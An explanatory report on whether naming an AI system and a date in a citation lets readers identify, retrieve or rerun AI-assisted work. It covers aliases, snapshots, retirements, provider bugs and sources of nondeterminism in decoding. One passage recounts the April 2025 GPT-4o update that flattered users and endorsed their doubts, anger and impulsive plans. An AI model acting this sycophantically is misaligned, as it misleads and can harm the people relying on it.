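# Whether citing an AI system by name and date makes assisted work traceable or reproducible

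## What would make AI-assisted work traceable or reproducible?

An AI citation is a reference or acknowledgement that names the AI system used in a piece of work, usually with a date. It is one kind of disclosure, which here means any statement that AI helped make the work. Journals, courts, newsrooms and schools began asking for disclosures after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many now want the system's name, and some also want the date.

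A short AI citation, such as "OpenAI, ChatGPT, 20 October 2026", looks like a reference to a book or a web page, but whether it works like one depends on what the reader wants to do. Some readers want to identify the system that answered. Others want to retrieve the exchange, including the author's prompts and the system's replies. Some may want to run the question again on the same system and compare the answers. Many only want to check whether a claim is true, and they may not need the system at all for that.

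### Four needs that come apart

If a student prints a whole chat in an appendix under the heading "ChatGPT", the reader can see every word but can't tell which model wrote the answers, because ChatGPT is a service that runs on several models. A programmer who reports sending 500 questions to `gpt-6-astra`, OpenAI's identifier for one particular model, has identified the system about as well as an outsider can. But if the programmer publishes none of the questions or answers, the reader has nothing to examine.

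Someone who can still read an old chat may not be able to run it again. On 11 March 2026 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, conversations that had used them would continue automatically on a newer model such as GPT-5.3 Instant. Someone who asks a follow-up question in a GPT-5.1 chat from February therefore gets a reply from a different model, in what looks like the same conversation.

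Readers can check an AI system's claims without reproducing its output. In *How to cite ChatGPT*, which explains the American Psychological Association's citation advice, Timothy McAdoo (2023) describes asking ChatGPT for sources to support what it had told him about the brain. It supplied five references. He found four of them online, but the fifth did not seem to exist, and its digital object identifier belonged to another article. He needed no version number for this search, and anyone else could repeat it today. Arithmetic is even easier to check, since a reader can test a chatbot's claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers.

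In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in asking when a scientist can rely on a closed model, one that users can reach only through its provider. They conclude that a closed model is good enough for generating candidate solutions that someone can then verify, and for showing that something is possible. It could in principle also be sufficient for measuring how a model behaves, but only if the provider guaranteed stable versions. The paper deliberately excludes the use of AI in writing papers, but the same reasoning applies. A historian who used ChatGPT to find a treaty can cite the treaty, whereas a sociologist who quotes ChatGPT to show that it is biased has no evidence except the output, so the identity of the system matters a great deal.

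### What the name refers to

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A separate step, called decoding, picks a token. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 and "Sydney" 0.04 (the numbers are invented). A decoder that always took the most likely token would write "Canberra" every time. Most systems pick partly at random, as Michaelov and colleagues note, and each pick changes the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities.

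The model generates its answer during the session, and the text survives only if the user or the provider keeps a copy. A later reader can't look it up in the model, which limits what a citation can achieve even when it identifies the system perfectly.

Most AI citations do not fully identify the system that produced the text. ChatGPT is the product a person uses, and the model is the network behind it that generates the text. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that the ordinary chat tab would use GPT-6 Sol for subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans. A setting called Pro used a third model, GPT-6 Astra. The example citation of 20 October fits all three, as well as the models in ChatGPT's separate areas for office work and coding. ChatGPT also has other parts that can change an answer, such as web search,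 filters and instructions the user never sees.

Naming the model helps, but it doesn't always identify the exact version used. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in the chat part of ChatGPT but kept the existing version in the work and coding parts, as the company explained in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. For a time, ChatGPT contained two versions of the model under the same name.

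Programmers can identify a model more exactly, because each request they send through an API, a channel that lets one program call another, carries a model identifier. Some identifiers refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, snapshots "let you lock in a specific version of the model". Other identifiers are aliases, names that the provider can point to a new snapshot. For example, `gpt-5.6` is an alias, and OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026 records that requests for it go to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

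A reader cannot tell from a model's name alone whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that moves to newer versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to put a date in its snapshot identifiers, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and offered `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the newest dated snapshot. It dropped the dates with the next generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same format as the older alias but refers to a single fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* page lists the belief that such names move to newer versions as a common misconception. To find out whether a cited name refers to a fixed snapshot, a reader has to check the provider's naming rules for that generation.

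### Traceable, reproducible, auditable

Arguments about AI disclosure often use the terms "traceable", "reproducible" and "auditable" loosely. Work is traceable if a reader can find out which system contributed what and can see the prompts and answers. Work is reproducible if someone else, with the same inputs and the same system, gets the same output or one that supports the same conclusion. Work is auditable if an outsider can test the author's account of the AI use against evidence that the author cannot freely change.

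The student's appendix shows why the last of these needs a separate term. The appendix would make the essay traceable if it also named the model. But the student assembled it, and could have left out the prompt that read "write the whole thing for me". A copy held by the university or the provider would be a different sort of evidence, because the student would not have chosen what it included.

"Reproducible" causes the most confusion, because scientific fields use it in contradictory ways. The usual reference in the United States is the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question, each with its own data.

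Reproducibility in this sense applies to rerunning a prompt on the same model, while replicability applies to the conclusion of the AI-assisted work. If a second team gathers new interviews, analyses them with another model or none, and reaches the same finding, it has replicated the finding but learned nothing about what the first team's chatbot wrote.

Whether AI-assisted work counts as reproducible depends on how closely a second output must match the first. For much ordinary computing, the National Academies expect "full bitwise reproduction", meaning the same numbers to the last digit, though for some questions they accept results within an agreed range of variation. That range is easy to set when a model only labels product reviews "positive" or "negative". There is no obvious measure for a page of prose, so someone has to judge whether two differently worded pages support the same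 conclusion. A claim that AI-assisted work is reproducible therefore means little unless its author has decided whether the outputs must match exactly or only within an agreed range.

The same committee found that a number of systematic attempts to reproduce computational results had failed more than half the time, mainly because the studies gave too little detail about data, code and workflow. Most of the original programs were of a kind that another scientist could run. A product name and a date supply far less detail than those studies did. Michaelov and colleagues accordingly treat the approximate version and the date of use as modestly useful, for helping a reader decide when *not* to assume that a system still behaves as reported. An open-weight model offers better prospects because anyone with suitable hardware can download, store and run it, and a stored copy does not change.

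For steps that involve chance and can't be reproduced even in principle, the National Academies recommend that researchers share the intermediate results and the outputs. For a chatbot, this means keeping the full transcript of prompts and answers. Readers can then see what the chatbot wrote, though they can't regenerate it, which seems the right compromise for most writing. Even an exact rerun would prove less than people tend to hope, because it can repeat a mistake. The committee notes that an undetected error in code produces the same wrong result each time. Similarly, if ChatGPT had given McAdoo the same fifth reference on every attempt, it would still have been a reference to an article that didn't exist.

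### How older citations work

Citation practices developed for sources that behave quite differently from a chatbot, and each familiar form of citation gives the reader something different.

| Citation | What it identifies | Can the reader retrieve the words? | Can the reader run it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, with edition and page | One fixed text | Yes, from any copy | Does not apply |
| Web page, with access date | A page as it stood on one day | If the page is unchanged or someone archived it | Does not apply |
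| Software, with version number | One version of a program | Not the output, unless the author shares it | Yes, given that version, the inputs and the settings |
| Personal communication | A person and an occasion | No, though the reader can ask the person | No |
| "ChatGPT", with date | A product and a day | Only if the author adds a link or transcript | Only as a new session, perhaps on another model |

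The date in an AI citation most resembles the access date in a citation of a web page. Stephen Downes, who blogs about learning and technology, recalls that a "retrieved" date never seemed useful to him for static documents but was vital for sources like Wikipedia. Wikipedia keeps its old revisions public, so a reader with the date can usually find the text as it stood that day. No comparable public archive exists of what ChatGPT told its users on 20 October 2026, so even an accurate date doesn't help a reader find the response.

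Software citation looks like a better model. *Software citation principles*, a 2016 statement from the scholarly communication group FORCE11, recommends that a citation help readers identify and access the specific version used, and that the identifier persist even after the software is gone. The names of AI systems often persist, but access to the version used does not. Better version numbers would also leave out part of the record. A statistician who cites a program can normally share the script and dataset as well, while an AI citation without the prompt is equivalent to giving only the program's name.

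In 2023, two major style guides differed on whether to cite a chat like a personal communication or like software. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* page compared a chat to an email or a phone call, because only the logged-in user who created the conversation could open its web address. Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide* defines personal communications as those that readers cannot recover on their own, and leaves them out of the reference list for that reason. McAdoo, writing for the American Psychological Association, agreed that other readers could not retrieve a chat, but objected that "there is no person communicating" and treated quoted chat text as the output of an algorithm, to be cited like software.

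Comparing an AI citation to a personal communication or a software citation makes it look slightly better than it is. A reader can ask the person cited in a personal communication whether the quotation is right, but a reader who asks ChatGPT gets a newly generated answer. A reader of a software citation can hope to obtain the cited version.

Public links to chats have since settled part of the dispute. TCU's *Generative AI References in Chicago Style 18th Edition* (2026) shows Chicago references that include such a link and appear in the bibliography. Augusta University reports that the American Psychological Association now recommends citing the specific chat. The Modern Language Association also prefers a stable, shareable address, according to the guidance reproduced on St. Charles Community College's *MLA AI* page. If the link works, a reader can retrieve the exchange much as they would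 a cited web page, but the link doesn't give them access to the model as it was then.

### Who answers for the text

One purpose of an AI citation, supporting human responsibility for the text, requires none of these measures. Chicago's 2023 advice answered a reader who had noticed that many scholarly publishers wanted authors to identify AI-generated content, insisted that humans take responsibility for it and refused to list an AI as an author. Taking responsibility means that a person vouches for the text, corrects it and takes the consequences if it is wrong. Chicago put ChatGPT in the author's place in the reference and the APA put OpenAI there, but neither would answer for an error in a student's essay.

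An author might write, "I used ChatGPT on 20 October 2026 to draft the summary of the trial, and I checked every figure against the published data." The reader cannot identify the model from this, see the exchange or run it again. But if a figure is wrong, the reader knows whom to contact and what checks that person claimed to have made. The statement would still be useful in this way if OpenAI shut down ChatGPT. Even a flawless transcript with a snapshot identifier might not show whether anyone had read the result before publication.

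Rules on AI citation tend not to separate these purposes. Augusta's guide gives the reason for citing AI as letting readers "understand, evaluate, and potentially replicate your work", and separately repeats the association's demand that authors verify AI-generated text and take responsibility for it. A name and a date help readers understand the work a little, but hardly help them replicate it. They can support responsibility, but that rests mainly on the author's undertaking in the sentence about the trial. A citation that reads only "OpenAI, ChatGPT, 20 October 2026" doesn't show whether anyone checked anything, and some readers will take it to imply that the AI is responsible for any mistakes.

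## Does a name and a date identify the model that answered?

To identify the model behind the citation "OpenAI, ChatGPT, 20 October 2026", a reader has to work out which snapshot (one version of a trained network) handled the author's request. The author's subscription and settings determine which named model is used, and if that name is an alias, the snapshot it refers to depends on the day. While the provider is replacing one snapshot with another, some users have the new one and others don't. Some products also switch between models partway through a task. The date helps identify the snapshot only if the provider has published what it changed and when.

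### From the product to the snapshot

Developers can use the alias `chat-latest` to request the model that ChatGPT's subscribers are using. OpenAI's changelog lists a new snapshot behind this alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The citation of 20 October falls between the last two, so a paying subscriber's chat probably used the October version. A product name and a date can hardly identify the model more precisely than that. The changelog doesn't give the four snapshots separate names, and anyone who requests `chat-latest` today gets the November version. In June the alias pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but since August it has pointed to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

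Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It switches a name like `gemini-flash-latest` to a new model with every release, after emailing developers two weeks' notice. That notice doesn't help someone who reads a developer's article a year later. A stable name such as `gemini-3.5-flash` is safer, though Google promises only that stable models "usually don't change".

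A date close to a release may not show which snapshot answered, even when the provider explains its aliases. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that it moved an alias to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of the release. An alias cited with a date in that week could refer to the old snapshot or the new one.

The same alias can also refer to different models on the same day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accepts aliases such as `sonnet`. According to Anthropic's documentation, `sonnet` means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, Sonnet 4.6 on its platform on Amazon's cloud, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, a separate service that Amazon runs. Two programmers could both report "Claude Code, sonnet" with the same date but have used models released about a year apart.

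Claude Code has a mode called `opusplan`, which plans a task with an Opus model and then switches to a Sonnet model to carry it out. A programmer who chooses this mode can report it, but users of other products may not know that more than one model was involved. Michaelov and colleagues point out that outsiders can't separate a language model's contribution from that of the rest of a closed system.

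### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's timeline of one GPT-4o update is detailed enough to test whether a date identifies the version. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness without changing the name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out a new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before the user's words, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Tuesday 29 April that free users had the earlier version back and paying users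 would get it later that day.

Suppose a student asked GPT-4o that week whether her business plan was sound and quoted the enthusiastic reply in an essay. A reader would want to know whether the reply came from the flattering version.

| What the citation gives | What a reader could work out |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Nothing useful, since several versions had that name during the year |
| GPT-4o, 23 April 2025 | Very probably the earlier version, unless she was one of the few users in OpenAI's trial of the new one |
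| GPT-4o, 24 or 25 April 2025 | Either version |
| GPT-4o, 26 April 2025 | The flattering version |
| GPT-4o, 27 April 2025 | The flattering version, with different instructions from late evening |
| GPT-4o, 28 April 2025 | Either version |
| GPT-4o, 29 April 2025 | Probably the earlier version on a free account, either version on a paid one |
| A snapshot identifier | The exact version of the model, but not the instructions it was following |

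On 24, 25 and 28 April, both versions were answering people under the same name. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so each overlap affected a great many conversations. Adding the time of day would help but wouldn't be enough to identify the version, because the reader would also need to know when the update reached this student's account, which she didn't know herself. Time zones are a smaller problem, because late Sunday night in San Francisco is already Monday morning in London.

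A snapshot identifier would have distinguished the two versions, but ChatGPT showed users only the name GPT-4o. Even a snapshot identifier would not have shown Sunday night's change, which gave the same model new instructions.

Even the clear answer for 26 April depends on the timeline OpenAI published on 2 May. The company admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle changes from then on. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in early May 2025, 9to5Google (2025) noticed that the Gemini app gave no sign of the change. Someone who used the app that week and wrote down only "Gemini 2.5 Pro" had no reason to think the day mattered.

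### What happened to GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known measurement of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that are now long out of date. They could do this because OpenAI then offered both snapshots of each model through its API. They sent each pair the same questions, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to a low 0.1.

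One of their eight tasks was to decide whether a number is prime. They used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and asked the models to think step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the same as random guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average response also shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, when it was usually just the word "No" in brackets.

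These are the figures from the revised paper. The first version tested only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported a much larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took it as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a test in which every correct answer is "yes" can't distinguish mathematical skill from a tendency to answer yes. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so in their view neither could do the task.

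Their argument depends on a distinction between capability and behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that developers repeat regularly, shapes how the model responds to a particular prompt. An update can therefore change a model's answers a lot while leaving its capabilities about the same.

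The revised paper supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the June version, which called almost 99% of all the numbers composite. It is less consistent with their account of the March version, which correctly identified about 70% of the composites and so wasn't calling every number prime. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and more than half of the composites in their range are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts like looking at the last digit. The March version may have been good at identifying easy composites and poor at identifying the rest.

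Both sides of the dispute over ability accept that GPT-4's answers changed, and that matters more to someone reading a citation than the dispute itself. When asked whether 17,077 is prime, GPT-4 answered correctly in March 2023 and wrongly in June. The share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 23.4%. A sociologist who quoted "GPT-4, 2023" as evidence of the model's political opinions could have been describing either version.

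Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, which made it easy for Narayanan and Kapoor to check the work. Both GPT-3.5 snapshots are no longer available, as Michaelov and colleagues note. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the experiment, though the published responses are still available to read.

### Faults and fixes under an unchanged name

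A provider can change a system's answers without replacing the model. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in its infrastructure, which runs on three kinds of hardware. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

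The bugs were intermittent, so two people using the same Claude model on the same day could get answers of different quality without either of them knowing. Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had found the causes and deployed fixes. Someone who had cited Claude correctly in August could learn only afterwards that the answer might have been faulty, and couldn't tell from the name and date whether it was.

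Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code that had a similar effect in spring 2026. From 4 March to 7 April, the tool's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, was medium instead of high. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. The models were still called Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and, for the last change, Opus 4.7.

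None of this affected programmers who called the models directly through the API. A citation of "Claude Opus 4.6, 8 April 2026" therefore omits the most important facts here, which are whether the author was using Claude Code and, if so, whether they had left the session idle for a long time. Anthropic told users about the first change in the product, but its staff initially struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Their own tests didn't reproduce the problems, so an outsider with only a name and a date would have had little chance of identifying them.

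Sometimes the date helps. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. On 25 September, it announced in its changelog that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised developers who used images to rerun their tests. The names stayed the same, but a reader who sees an X-ray description credited to "`gpt-6-sol`, 23 September 2026" now has good reason to distrust the description.

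Other changes have no published explanation. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 prompts about blood glucose meters to several commercial models, five times on each of two consecutive days. Within each day, Google's `gemini-3.8-flash` gave each prompt the same label in all five runs, but between days the label changed for one prompt on one Google service and for two on another. Few labels changed, but the full answers also differed much more often between days than within a day. Something probably changed between the two days even though the identifier stayed the same.

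Suzuki also found that, with the same version and settings, `claude-haiku-4-5` gave varying answers to 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's API but to only 2 through Amazon Bedrock. A record of the model would have to include the service the author used.

### What providers promise now

Michaelov and colleagues call all this the versioning problem. A researcher who reports how a model behaves assumes that its past answers are evidence about whatever has the same name today, and incomplete version information undermines that assumption. They argue that to reduce the problem, a provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give people reason to trust that it is doing both. As of March 2026, they knew of no provider that did all three.

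Current policies come fairly close to ensuring that an exact version name identifies one fixed model. Anthropic now promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing model identifier (the weights are the numbers a network learns in training). It says the surrounding systems, including safety filters and the software that picks each token, can still change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI makes a similar promise for its snapshots, but it lists GPT-6 Astra only under the undated name `gpt-6-astra`, and the image bug shows that answers can change noticeably under such a name. Google's wording is weaker than either promise because it includes the qualifier "usually".

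None of the three companies keeps its models on general offer for long. OpenAI's list of retirements and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give the last day for each of these snapshots:

| Snapshot | Last day | Time since the date in its name |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
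| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |

Academic papers can easily take a year to get from experiment to publication, so a reader may first see a result when the model behind it is about to be retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI generally gives at least six months, but it gave GPT-4o's remaining snapshots three, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. Those periods give companies time to move their software to a newer model but are little help to a scientist who wants to repeat someone else's study. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of its policy.

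Providers have done least to meet the condition of trust. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, quote OpenAI's promise not to make changes to a pinned model "that impact the outputs", and remark that nobody has shown how far the promise holds in practice. Outsiders can run statistical tests on the answers, but they can't inspect a closed model. So the claim that no provider offers fixed and lasting versions with good assurances is still right in December 2026. Anthropic's explicit promise about weights has narrowed the gap, which is now mostly in how long versions last and how anyone could verify them.

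Better versioning alone wouldn't make most published work reproducible. Angermeir and colleagues examined 18 software engineering studies from 2024 that had used OpenAI's models and seemed to provide everything needed to rerun them. For thirteen, the materials turned out to be incomplete or unusable. The team reran the other five and fully reproduced none of them, although two seemed partly reproducible. Changes to the models may explain some of the differences, but most of the studies couldn't be rerun at all because of what their authors had left out.

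### When the model is gone

A developer who sends a request to a retired model through an API can tell that the model is no longer available. Requests to Anthropic's retired models fail, and requests to Google's typically return an error because Google permanently deactivates them. In ChatGPT, however, old GPT-5.1 chats continued on a newer model, so a reader testing a citation could easily mistake the new model's reply for evidence about the old one.

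A retired model can sometimes still be used. OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, so a snapshot removed from Anthropic's API may still be available through them. Anthropic still offers one retired model, Claude Opus 3, to paying subscribers and, on request, through its API, but it hasn't committed to doing the same for every model. It has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. A court or regulator may one day be able to have a test repeated using preserved weights, but an ordinary reader can't do so now.

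Governments can remove a model too, with much less warning. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anyone who planned to rerun a prompt on one of them had to wait until they returned on 1 July, however exactly the original author had recorded the version. The date is still useful here, because if a paper credits either model with an answer given on 20 June, a reader has reason to ask how the author got it.

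## Would the same model give the same answer twice?

Even if a reader knows exactly which snapshot wrote an answer and the provider still offers it, sending it the same prompt will usually produce different wording and sometimes a different conclusion. This is partly because most systems deliberately choose each token partly at random. Even when a programmer turns this randomness off, answers can still vary because of how computers add numbers.

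### Temperature and chance

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, which gives the highest-scoring token a larger share of the probability.

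Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2.0 and 1.8. At a temperature of 1, $e^{2.0}$ is 7.39 and $e^{1.8}$ is 6.05, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/13.44, or 55.0%, and the second has 45.0%. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula doubles the scores to 4.0 and 3.6, and the probabilities become 59.9% and 40.1%. Because the scores are so close, halving the temperature hardly makes the choice more repeatable. Two separate runs would choose the same token 50.5% of the time at temperature 1 and 52% at 0.5.

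As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at exactly 0. Software instead treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which programmers call greedy decoding.

Most tokens are easier to predict than this one, but even a short answer contains many of them. Suppose two runs that have matched so far agree on each new token with probability 0.95. The probability that they agree on all 200 tokens of a longish paragraph is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500. The 0.95 is invented, and the real probability changes from token to token. With a probability of 0.999, the two paragraphs would match 82% of the time. Once the runs differ, each continues from its own text, so they seldom produce matching text again.

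A programmer who doesn't use greedy decoding can still try to remove the randomness by setting a seed, a number that starts the random-number generator. The same seed should produce the same sequence of random draws. If computers did exact arithmetic, either a fixed seed or temperature 0 would make an unchanged model give the same answer word for word.

### Rounding and server load

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models commonly run in a format called BF16, which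 is even less precise.

The order of addition can change even when the prompt doesn't, because a provider's server processes requests from many users together, in batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. A user who sends the same prompt at a busy time and at a quiet time may get different answers.

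*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that many programmers were mostly wrong to blame varying answers on the unpredictable order in which the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. A typical server would also repeat itself exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what other people are asking.

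To measure the effect, the company asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

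The type and number of GPUs also change the rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small open-weight models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or roughly three problems, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. On the same problems, the accuracy of the two non-reasoning models had standard deviations below 2 points. Reasoning models are affected most because they write at length before answering, so an early difference has more text in which to grow.

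In one of their examples, the two most likely next words were "know" and "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, where the two differed by only 0.01 percentage points.

More precise arithmetic nearly removed the problem. On a larger set of mathematics questions, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, which keeps about three times as many binary digits after the first. But FP32 doubles the memory and time needed, and Yuan and colleagues consider it impractical for many commercial services. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence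 below 3.4%.

Rounding matters when tokens are nearly tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Reproducibility* by recording token probabilities instead of finished texts. They ran each setting 50 times, using four models, four types of GPU and several batch sizes. The probabilities shifted noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The scores varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. If rounding adds 0.01 to a token's score, a probability of 55% rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, while a probability of 99% rises by only a hundredth of a point.

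All four models behaved similarly, as did four versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues infer that some models seem less repeatable mainly because their answers are longer or involve more near ties between candidate tokens. They suggest that the token probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how much other runs would differ, which would spare researchers many repeated runs.

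The same shifts can change the output even when the seed is fixed. Suppose the seed produces a random draw of 0.549, and the software picks the first token whenever the draw is below that token's probability. If that probability shifts from 0.550 to 0.548, the software picks the second token instead.

### What it costs to get identical text

Software can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. This method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

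The slowdown has since shrunk. Suzuki's 2026 study of documents about blood glucose meters also included open-weight models. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times each to Gemma 4 31B from eight senders at once. With ordinary serving, the full text varied for 58 prompts and the label for 5. With batch-invariant serving, the five answers to each prompt were identical, and the run took 66 minutes instead of 56, or 18% longer. According to the paper, newer software reduces the slowdown further in some conditions, but one of the three models tested couldn't run in batch-invariant mode.

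These guarantees hold only for a fixed set-up. When Suzuki moved the work to another type of GPU, 30 of 650 labels changed with identical prompts. Eleven days later, a second machine with the same type of GPU as the first replacement reproduced its results exactly. A setting that controls how the server divides up long prompts also changed some answers when several requests arrived together. Suzuki works for the company that sells the system, and nobody outside it has yet repeated the work. However, the finding about batches agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's.

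Someone who runs an open-weight model can make an answer exactly repeatable if they record the model file, the serving software and its settings, and the type of GPU. A customer of a closed model can't control most of these or even find out what they were.

### Which settings users can still control

Advice on reproducible AI work often tells researchers to set the temperature to 0 and report it. For many current commercial models, they no longer can. Suzuki asked for temperature 0 and a fixed seed through several providers' APIs in October 2026:

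| Model | Temperature | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna | Rejected | Accepted |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Not accepted |
| Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Not accepted |
| Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accepted but ignored | Accepted |
| Gemma 4 31B on Suzuki's own server | Accepted | Accepted |

Providers withdrew the temperature setting gradually. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, records that Anthropic had removed the sampling settings by Claude Opus 4.7. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommended leaving the temperature unchanged. For the next version, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that the system will ignore any custom value. A researcher who sends "temperature 0" to that model gets no error message, so they could report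 the setting in good faith without knowing that it had no effect.

Even when a model accepts a setting meant to make its answers repeatable, they may still vary. Both OpenAI models accepted a seed of 0, but their wording varied on all 70 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, without the extra reasoning that newer models do, but through Anthropic's own API its label still changed on 4 prompts. OpenAI calls its seeds "best effort", and Anthropic warns in its glossary that temperature 0 is not fully deterministic.

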